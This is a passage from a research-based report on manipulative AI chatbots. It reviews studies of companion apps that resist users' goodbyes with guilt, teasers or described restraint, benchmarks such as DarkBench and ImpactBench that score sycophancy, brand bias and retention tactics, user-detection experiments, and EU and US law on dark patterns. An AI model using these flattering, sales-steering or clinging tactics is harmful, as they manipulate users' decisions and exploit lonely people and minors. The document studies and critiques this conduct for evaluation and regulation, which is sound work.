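The paper's headline figure is 37.4%, the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, the average is about 31%. The most common tactic, used in roughly a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at a reason to stay or pressed the user with questions. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion refused to let the user go, sometimes by describing physical restraint.

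Some of this behaviour may be role-play. De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users may like a character such as a vampire to be possessive. They say it is unclear whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from neither, and whether the companies know how common it is. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion doesn't have to behave like this, though one app isn't enough to show that its purpose is the reason.

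The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

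| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Hostile or uneasy answers | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | not measured | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
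| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

The percentages of hostile or uneasy answers come from a sample of people who wrote at least one more message. The paper's headline claim, that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×", rests on the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds. That is a small delay for one person on one evening, but perhaps not for someone who says goodbye at 1 a.m. every night.

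People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The teaser made them curious. In a repeat with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and it did not make people expect more enjoyment from carrying on. The other replies provoked what psychologists call reactance, the anger people feel when their freedom to choose is threatened. This led them to write more, but mostly to object. One participant replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Across the sampled conversations, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were going, and 43% answered politely.

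Some of the extra messages in the experiment may reflect ordinary manners, because each manipulative reply invited an answer while the polite one closed the conversation. The researchers did not include a harmless question, such as "Any plans for tonight?", for comparison. The participants also hadn't decided for themselves to leave, and had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might find an appeal much harder to refuse, or might have learned to ignore it.

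The teaser kept people chatting longest and did not detectably increase their intention to quit. A company that watched only usage and complaints would soon drop the message about grabbing the user's arm and keep the teaser, so it can't rely on angry users to alert it to the teaser.

An AI companion may have a good reason to delay someone who is leaving. If it says "Before you go, your prescription runs out tomorrow", the user has the information and can leave. But she has to stay to find out whether the message matters if it says only "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you". An auditor could check transcripts for this difference.

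Apps can also appeal to users through the interface. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five widely used companion apps by signing up, using the features, paying for a subscription and then cancelling it. HiWaifu displays a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever the user closes a chat. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. The researchers found that all five apps had highly human-like designs and substantial dark patterns aimed at both engagement and payment. Their method does not show how much more people spend because of these designs.

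### Lonely users, willing users and the defence of warmth

De Freitas and other colleagues found in an earlier study that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Their data included 314 people who talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. Relief from loneliness is a real benefit for someone with nobody to talk to, but a week is too short to show whether a companion eventually leads people towards human company or replaces it.

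The possible harms are also serious. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. The allegations concern much more than goodbyes or flattery, but many users are young. In an American survey cited by Rauh and colleagues, 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, and as many as a third had discussed an important matter with one instead of with a person.

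One defence of these products is that many users choose the features knowingly. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people set a chatbot's personality themselves, and their trust in automation was higher after using it than before. An adult who asks for a jealous character has no grounds for complaint when it objects to her leaving. The defence is weaker if the behaviour is a default she never chose, if the user is a child, or if she can't switch the behaviour off when she changes her mind. Choosing a personality also doesn't guarantee that a user's trust is well placed, and *From Fixed to Flexible* warns that human-like features can encourage misplaced trust.

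Another defence is that warmth is not manipulation, since people can be kind without deceiving anyone and a cold assistant would be no more honest. One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which varied the tone of the advice separately from its content, supports this. Whether the advice agreed with people affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. A developer could therefore keep the friendly tone and remove the undeserved agreement. Only making the model sound more clinical would probably achieve little.

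That experiment tested a single reply about an imagined quarrel, so it can't rule out that months of warmth make people more willing to take a companion's advice. If warmth builds trust, as Kadambi and colleagues' results suggest, an operator could spend a year earning that trust honestly and then use it to sell an expensive subscription. To check whether the warmth depends on what the user does for the company, a tester could have some simulated users accept an upgrade and others decline it, then compare how the companion treats them afterwards.

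Removing a feature can also hurt people. When Replika withdrew erotic role-play, users reported something like grief, according to research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. An operator that decides its companion has become too clingy would do better to warn users and change it gradually than to change its personality overnight. Changing how it responds to goodbyes is an easier first step, because the companion can let people leave without acting differently in the rest of the conversation.

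## Measuring influence over decisions

To test whether an AI system steers people, researchers can record the model's output, what users notice, what users choose, or how users fare afterwards. These measures can give very different results for the same system. In the e-book experiment, most readers who talked to a persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book, and few noticed a slant. An auditor who checked only whether readers kept their books would have found nothing wrong.

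Studies can measure whether a model's reply is slanted, whether it changes the user's decision, whether the user recognises it as persuasion, and whether the user ends up worse off. None of these measures can substitute for another. A slanted reply has no influence on a user who ignores it. People can follow a recommendation they recognise as a sales pitch, or change their minds because of one they took for neutral advice, and the change may leave them better off. Tests of what the model says are the most convenient because they need no human participants, but they are the least direct measure of what happens to users.

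### DarkBench

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to count dark patterns in language models in *DarkBench*. They wrote sample prompts by hand for six categories of dark pattern, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results, which left 660 prompts. Fourteen models answered each prompt once. Three models then judged whether each answer showed the dark pattern its prompt was meant to bring out.

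| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation or advice on committing a crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Giving the impression of being a person | 35% |
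| Brand bias | Making the developer's own company or products look better | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Kran and colleagues designed the prompts behind the 48% figure to elicit dark patterns, and they say models are expected to show them under such conditions. Later papers sometimes omit this qualification and cite the figure as a sign that the behaviour is common. A benchmark of this kind can help compare models, but it cannot measure how often they show dark patterns in ordinary use.

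Harmful generation is an odd category to include. If someone asks for advice on committing a crime and the model provides it, the model has failed a safety test, but it hasn't steered the user's decision. Leaving the category out barely changes the overall average, which falls to 47%, but it reorders some of the models. GPT-4o drops from 55% to 50%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash rises from 53% to 57%. A company choosing between these two would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it counted harmful generation as a dark pattern. Sneaking is also debatable, since a summary can garble a text without pushing the reader towards anything.

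The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were also among the models under test. Kran and colleagues used three judges to limit favouritism, and human experts checked samples of the verdicts. Even so, the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models' answers than the other two judges did. (In the rerun of the flight-booking tests, the choice of judge moved one result by 24 percentage points.)

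The benchmark also left out the private system prompts that companies use in their products, so ChatGPT could do better or worse than the bare GPT-4o model. The results also don't support the paper's claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A model might have learned the preference from its training text without anyone intending it, and outputs alone don't show whether it was intended.

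A low score isn't very reassuring either. Sycophancy had the lowest rate of DarkBench's six categories, yet the models that Cheng and colleagues later tested sided with about half of the Reddit writers whom readers had judged to be wrong. The two tests used different models and definitions, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer who had only the DarkBench score might have concluded that sycophancy was a minor problem.

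### Longer conversations in ImpactBench

DarkBench scores one reply at a time, but steering often builds up over a conversation. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) address this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* by simulating six-turn conversations. One model plays the user, writing with typos and pursuing both an ordinary goal and a hidden one meant to draw out bad behaviour. Another model then reads the whole conversation and decides whether a particular behaviour occurred.

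The benchmark covers 809 behaviours from 26 sources, of which 460 are desirable and 349 harmful. The team tested each behaviour on ten models in three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version, which produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

Counting good behaviour separately is a useful addition, because a model can avoid manipulation by being unhelpful. The benchmark also covers users' independence more directly than DarkBench does. On agency and purpose, models passed 56.0% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 43.9% of those for harmful behaviour. They did worse on learning, passing 45.9% and 16.3%, often because they did students' analysis for them.

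MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a conversation about a job offer. The model first offered a balanced way to think about the decision, but told the user to turn the job down when pressed for a definite answer. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this. It is less clear whether this was a failure, because someone who asks a friend "What would you do?" usually wants an answer, and refusing to give one doesn't obviously respect the user's autonomy more.

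Experts find such cases hard too. When an outside panel rated conversations for 18 of the behaviours, its majority view matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases. But the panel members often disagreed with one another, with agreement ranging from 0.12 to 0.54 across behaviours on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask when an attempt to keep someone engaged becomes manipulative. In emotional conversations, models avoided encouraging the user to continue only 1.7% of the time. This may mean that nearly every model does something wrong, or that the criterion also catches harmless offers of further help.

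No real users took part in the benchmark, as MIT Media Lab makes clear, although its name suggests that it measures effects on people. The scores come from stress tests, so they don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects users. For example, passing a test for supporting a user's agency doesn't show that the model makes anyone more autonomous.

### Noticing a dark pattern when someone asks

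In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what users notice by interviewing 34 people aged 18 to 29 who regularly used language models. Each participant read eleven short scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario paired a user's question with two replies in random order, one with a dark pattern and one without. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

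Thirty-one of the 34 people objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexual with a 14-year-old. The same number objected when a question about bedroom lighting led to unrequested product recommendations. Fewer people recognised the subtler patterns: 19 recognised padding that dragged out an answer, 17 excessive flattery, and 15 a reply that concealed its sources.

The paper gives two overall recognition rates that don't match. One is 310 recognised patterns out of a possible 374 (82.9%), or about nine per person. The other is an average of roughly 7.5 out of eleven (68%). The higher rate may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern. For example, the paper gives the number of people who recognised flattery as 17 in one place and 25 in another.

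Both figures are far above the 22.3% of e-book readers who noticed a slant in similar sales talk. The method probably explains much of the difference. Participants saw two replies side by side and were asked about manipulation, which gave them a comparison and a reason to be suspicious. One woman found a chatbot's praise for stopping medication heart-warming until she read the more cautious reply next to it. Ordinary users almost never see a second reply, so the interviews show what people can recognise under favourable conditions. The sample was also small, young and mostly well educated.

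Recognising a pattern also didn't always make people dislike it. In 57 of the 310 cases (18.4%), participants preferred the reply with the dark pattern. One liked a flattering estimate of her IQ even though she didn't entirely believe it. But only one of the 31 people who spotted the product recommendations preferred the reply containing them. A survey that counts only how many people notice a pattern won't show that they object much more strongly to product recommendations than to flattery.

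### Warnings from an animated dog

An experiment published in August 2026 measured both whether people noticed dark patterns and what they chose. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern, such as flattery or a false claim to remember the smell of fresh bread. After each one, the participant made a choice, such as picking between two hotels after the chatbot had praised the more expensive, lower-rated one.

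There were five groups of 30. One had no help. Two read a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example. For the other two, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate model detected a dark pattern. One group could dismiss the dog's warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Everyone could flag a suspicious message by clicking an icon.

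| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median participant in every group flagged nothing, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. But people who saw the dismissable warnings followed 53.7% of the chatbot's recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without help. An evaluator who measured only flagging would have missed this effect.

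Participants probably noticed more than they flagged. The group without help had no explanation of what a dark pattern was, and people in the warning groups may have seen little point in flagging a message when the dog had already barked at it. In a survey afterwards, participants in all groups gave middling ratings when asked whether dark patterns had been present, which suggests they were vaguely suspicious. The ratings didn't differ significantly between groups, so they wouldn't have shown the effect of the warnings either.

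The dismissable warning was the only intervention with a statistically significant effect. The briefing's effect was somewhat smaller and narrowly missed significance, so this doesn't establish that the warning works better than a briefing. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so the experiment also doesn't show that making people type a reply makes a warning less effective. With 30 people in each group, it could detect only fairly large effects.

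It is also unclear whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more reluctant to accept suggestions. In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector raised about four alarms per person on messages that were supposed to be harmless. The paper doesn't report a comparison of choices after harmless messages, so the warnings may have discouraged people from following good advice too. The hotel results are more encouraging, since half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings. However, choosing the worse hotel cost participants nothing, and people spending their own money might have been more careful even without warnings.

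### Why a compliance rate isn't a measure of influence

The 71.7% in the group without help is a compliance rate, the share of choices in which people chose what the system pushed. It doesn't show how much the dark patterns influenced anyone, because no group had the same conversations without them. The dark patterns added about 7 percentage points if people would have accepted 65% of the same suggestions from a neutral chatbot, or about 32 if they would have accepted 40%.

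Participants followed 77.0% of the recommendations that came with flattery but only 29.3% of those that favoured one brand over another. These rates alone don't show which pattern had more influence, because participants may have made some of the same choices anyway. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe flattery as strongly shaping choices, but its high rate may mostly mean that the suggestions were sensible. Favouring a brand could have had a strong influence despite the lower rate. If 10% of people would have chosen the favoured brand from neutral descriptions, the chatbot nearly tripled its share.

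People also follow a lot of advice that nobody designed to manipulate them. In Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, the UK AI Security Institute's researchers describe a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. (Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the same paper for 6,474 participants and a rate of up to 79%, presumably from a later version.)

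That is slightly higher than the compliance rate in the experiment with scripted dark patterns. But GPT-4o had no product to sell, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, which made up about 0.09% of its messages. A high compliance rate is not by itself a sign of manipulation, since many people may have followed the advice because it was sensible or because they already meant to see a doctor or update their CV.

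The control group doesn't solve the problem, because the hobby chatbot gave advice too, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it. The 16-point gap reflects differences in people's willingness to act on different kinds of advice, such as calling a doctor and trying a new recipe. To measure influence, the researchers would have had to compare how many people took a particular action, such as calling a doctor, with and without the chatbot's advice. In a cleaner comparison from the same trial, giving the chatbot personal information about randomly selected users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect of the design is real but small, and it may only mean that the advice suited people better.

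Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, with rates above 60% even for the most serious problems. They take this as a worrying sign that people don't adjust their trust to the risk. But if the advice was sound, following it was reasonable, and someone with a serious problem has more reason to act. Testing whether people trust a chatbot too much requires varying the quality of its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice, so they evidently don't accept everything a chatbot tells them.

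### Measuring how people fare

The British trial also measured well-being with standard questionnaires. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups had similar scores. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not, but the same was true in the hobby group. The improvement may have more to do with the kind of person who acts on suggestions than with the advice.

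The chatbot's advice apparently had a large influence on what people did, but it did not make them measurably happier or unhappier than a chat about gardening would have. This is a reason not to assume that a popular adviser is a beneficial one. However, general well-being is a crude measure of whether advice was good. Someone who finally has a mole checked may have made an excellent decision and still score no higher on a mood questionnaire three weeks later.

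The right measure of welfare depends on the decision. For flights, evaluators could record the price people paid and how well the flight met the aims they stated beforehand. For a subscription, they could check how many people still used it after three months. For a companion app, they might need to look at sleep or time with friends. Satisfaction scores alone are not enough, because people tend to rate agreeable systems highly. Evaluators should report the welfare measure alongside the influence figure, because that figure can be the same for good advice and for a sales pitch.

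### An influence test for an assistant

An operator could measure a system's influence over decisions with an experiment and report the results beside accuracy, robustness and bias. The experiment would randomly assign users to either the system's design or a reference design. The main outcome would be the choices users actually make. The experiment would also include a measure of welfare and give separate results for different groups of users.

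For the invented booking assistant, the reference design could be a plain table with the same flights and facts in the same order. The operator might also test a version of the assistant without the instruction to favour sponsors. Comparing the original assistant with the table shows the effect of the whole product, and comparing it with the version without that instruction isolates the effect of the sponsorship. The operator should commit publicly to the reference design before seeing any results. Otherwise it could try several and report the one that makes the assistant look best, such as a travel website that already pushes expensive fares.

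The operator then assigns customers to the versions at random and counts all of them, including those who leave without booking. If a pushy assistant drives away half of the sceptical customers, those who remain will look unusually keen on the expensive flight, even if the assistant persuaded nobody. The way missing choices are counted can matter quite a lot. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 18% of the choices after the last dark pattern in each task were missing, and the researchers counted them as refusals.

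The main outcome should be what people book, because intentions and later memories are less reliable. Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of their actions, and note that some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some weeks later, the operator could tell a sample of customers how the assistant worked and what commissions it earned, then ask them the endorsement question.

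Influence also needs to be calculated separately for each group, using that group's own reference figure. In the British trial, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. They may have raised problems that were easier to act on, so the chatbot didn't necessarily influence them more. A booking company should at least check whether the assistant's influence differs by income, age and familiarity with AI.

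The experiment should also use the kind of decision the product is for. Results varied so much between domains in Google DeepMind's manipulation studies that a test with flights isn't enough to clear the same model for selling insurance.

For the booking assistant, the resulting report might look like this, with invented figures for the tests that earlier examples did not cover:

| Criterion | Result |
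|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% of claims about fares, times and baggage correct |
| Robustness | Same recommendation after 97% of rewordings |
| Bias | 30-point gap between richer and poorer customers in purchases of the $1,300 flight |
| Influence | 35 points towards the $1,300 flight, compared with a plain table |
| Influence by group | 50 points for richer customers, 20 for poorer ones |
| Welfare | $245 more spent per customer, with no better fit to the aims they stated beforehand |

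### How many people it takes

The main practical obstacle is the number of people. Suppose 20% of customers choose an option from the reference design, and the operator wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

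n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.30 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions. The answer is about 293 people per group, or 586 in total for two designs.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 people per group, and a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500. Comparing the assistant's influence on different groups of users also takes more people. To detect a 10-point difference between its influence on richer and poorer customers, the operator would need about four times as many people as for the basic 10-point test, or roughly 2,300 in all, even with equal numbers of richer and poorer customers.

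These numbers help explain why developers usually test outputs instead. Kran and colleagues collected 9,240 replies without recruiting any users, and anyone can rerun the same 660 prompts on a new model. An experiment with people takes longer, costs more and may be out of date by the time it is finished, since a new system prompt can change the assistant overnight. A sensible compromise would be to run output tests on every version and reserve experiments with people for major changes or suspicious output results. For example, if moving the commission from one airline to another changes the wording of the recommendations, the operator has a good reason to find out whether it also changes what people book.

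The number of participants required is a weaker excuse for a company whose product already has many users. A busy travel site could assign 586 customers to different designs in an afternoon, and companies that run A/B tests already have the means to do it. They would need to include an even-handed design in the comparison and measure outcomes for customers as well as sales.

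## What the law and developers' own rules forbid

No general rule in the EU or the United States requires operators to run an influence test before releasing an assistant, but several laws forbid some kinds of steering. They differ in whom they bind, whether the steering must be intentional, how strongly a design must affect a choice, and whether the user must suffer harm. These differences affect whether a law covers the hypothetical booking assistant, which uses truthful but one-sided language to recommend a $1,300 flight that earns the operator a commission.

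### The rules now in force

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
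- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines don't require human intent to deceive, only that the system uses manipulative techniques. The ban could therefore cover a model that learned to manipulate in training without anyone planning it, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude such a model. The Commission gives a general-purpose chatbot as an example and expects its provider to build in safeguards before release. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still read "purposefully" more strictly.

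Since February 2024, Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has forbidden online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. A breach requires neither intent nor proof of harm. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores material from its users and shows it to the public, so Article 25 covers marketplaces but generally not a chatbot that answers one person in private. Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling.

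In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. The Act doesn't mention dark patterns, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it and a law on online subscriptions against them. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

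California's privacy law addresses autonomy most directly, defining a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The definition has been in force since 2023, but it mostly determines whether someone's consent to the use of personal data is valid. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because customers needed two steps to refuse advertising cookies and only one to accept them.

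| Rule | Whom it binds | Intent | Effect on choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies that provide or use AI systems | Not required, according to the guidelines | Appreciably impairs an informed decision and changes it | Significant |
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | Not required | Deceives, manipulates or materially impairs free decisions | Not required |
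| FTC Act, deception | Most businesses | Not required | Likely to mislead reasonable customers on a material point | No separate proof |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Most businesses | Not required | Customers can't reasonably avoid the injury | Substantial, and greater than the benefits |
| California privacy law | Larger businesses and those that trade in data | A factor, not a requirement | Substantially impairs autonomy or choice, mainly about data | Not required |

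### The sponsored flight under current law

If the booking assistant kept its commission secret, the AI Act's ban would probably not apply. The assistant does change decisions, but paying $700 more for a later start and a checked bag is hardly significant harm, and according to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising practices that obey other laws are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban might still apply because it also covers harm to groups, and small losses to many customers add up. It would apply much more clearly to an assistant that steered people in debt towards payday loans.

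Article 25 of the DSA doesn't cover this case either. If the travel company sells flights itself, it isn't an online platform, and if it runs a marketplace, consumer law applies instead.

A company whose AI system hides a commercial purpose would mainly have a problem with EU consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding that purpose as a misleading omission when it is likely to change what the average consumer buys. The directive's blacklist also includes search results that don't disclose payments for a higher position. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a system that the Act doesn't prohibit can still break consumer law.

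The FTC would probably consider the hidden commission deceptive too. In 2020 it reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that promised objective rankings of loans while selling the higher positions. The booking assistant never promised to be objective, so the case against it is harder to make, though many customers would assume it was. California's definition best describes what went wrong, but it doesn't apply because choosing a flight isn't a choice about personal data.

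If the company added the line "We earn a commission on this flight" above the recommendation and changed nothing else, it would no longer be omitting the commission. That would remove most of the case against it under European and American consumer law, since sellers are generally free to praise what they sell. But labels and a warning made little difference to what readers chose in the e-book experiment, so the company might solve its legal problem and still keep most of the extra sales.

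### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and add new rules for digital markets. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The introduction to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert comments, mentions a timetable under which the whole Act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

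Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that it would bind every trader with an online interface, whatever the business model. It would therefore cover a travel company that sells its own flights, which Article 25 does not. Where the two laws overlap, the DSA would take precedence.

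Under the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, a blacklist would ban 62 practices in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These ten include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, which sounds like confirmshaming. The Commission could add patterns to the digital part of the list without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) want this power to cover the whole blacklist. They expect a dispute over the limits of the power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council.

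A proposed EU regulation would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements of consumer law across the EU. At present the Commission can coordinate national authorities but can't enforce consumer law itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The regulation would replace a directive partly because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly, without national laws to implement them.

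### Chatbots that recommend and agents that buy

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, had argued in 2025 that the Digital Fairness Act should explicitly cover AI agents (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). On the day of publication, Sibony and colleagues left open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough in this area. The proposal's articles apply to agents and, less directly, to some chatbots.

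Article 26 covers "automated systems", which Article 3 defines as software that can take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this includes both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many sellers. The software counts even if the user approves every purchase. On first use, customers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for instance by setting a maximum price) or none.

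Article 26(4)(b) overrides that choice if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller. The agent must then disclose this and get the customer's confirmation. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". A provider funded by subscriptions could let its agent buy without asking, but one that earns commissions would have to get the customer to confirm each purchase.

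That is a good safeguard against an agent that spends money while its owner is asleep. It is weaker against a sales pitch, since someone who has just read a warm paragraph about the $1,300 flight will probably confirm it. A shop also profits from everything it sells, so if that counts as a conflict of interest, customers using the shop's own assistant will see the same warning at every purchase and may learn to click through it.

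An assistant that recommends a flight and then links to the airline's website doesn't conclude contracts, so Article 26 would apparently not apply to it, however strongly it steers people. The article also excludes financial services, so it would not protect Dana from her pension assistant.

The general ban in Article 10 would have to cover these cases. A chatbot's web page or app is surely an online interface, but it is less certain that each sentence the model writes is part of how the trader designs or operates it. Courts would have good reason to include those sentences, because Article 10 would otherwise not cover nearly all of the influence in the e-book experiment.

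| Rule | Commission hidden | Commission disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably lawful, since the harm is small | Probably lawful |
| DSA, Article 25 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Current EU consumer law | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Probably deceptive | Probably lawful |
| California privacy law | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Proposed Article 10 | Probably unlawful | Depends on what "manipulate" means |
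| Proposed Article 26, if the assistant can book | Unlawful | Lawful if the customer confirms |

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is one of the first laws specifically for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

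An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. An adult who says goodbye and gets the reply "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" therefore has no obvious claim under the law, although that message kept people chatting longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

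The EU proposal might cover some of these appeals. It treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so pressure to stay could be unfair even when the user buys nothing. The blacklist also includes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). An AI companion that objects three times when a user says goodbye could be covered, though a single teaser probably wouldn't be. Article 17 lists certain AI interactions, along with autoplay and endless scrolling, as features that can encourage compulsive use. It mainly requires that users be able to turn such features off.

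American regulators have moved slowly. In January 2025 a group of youth and technology organisations asked the FTC to investigate Replika, alleging that its advertising was misleading and that its design fosters emotional dependence. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from them. The FTC uses such orders to collect information, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

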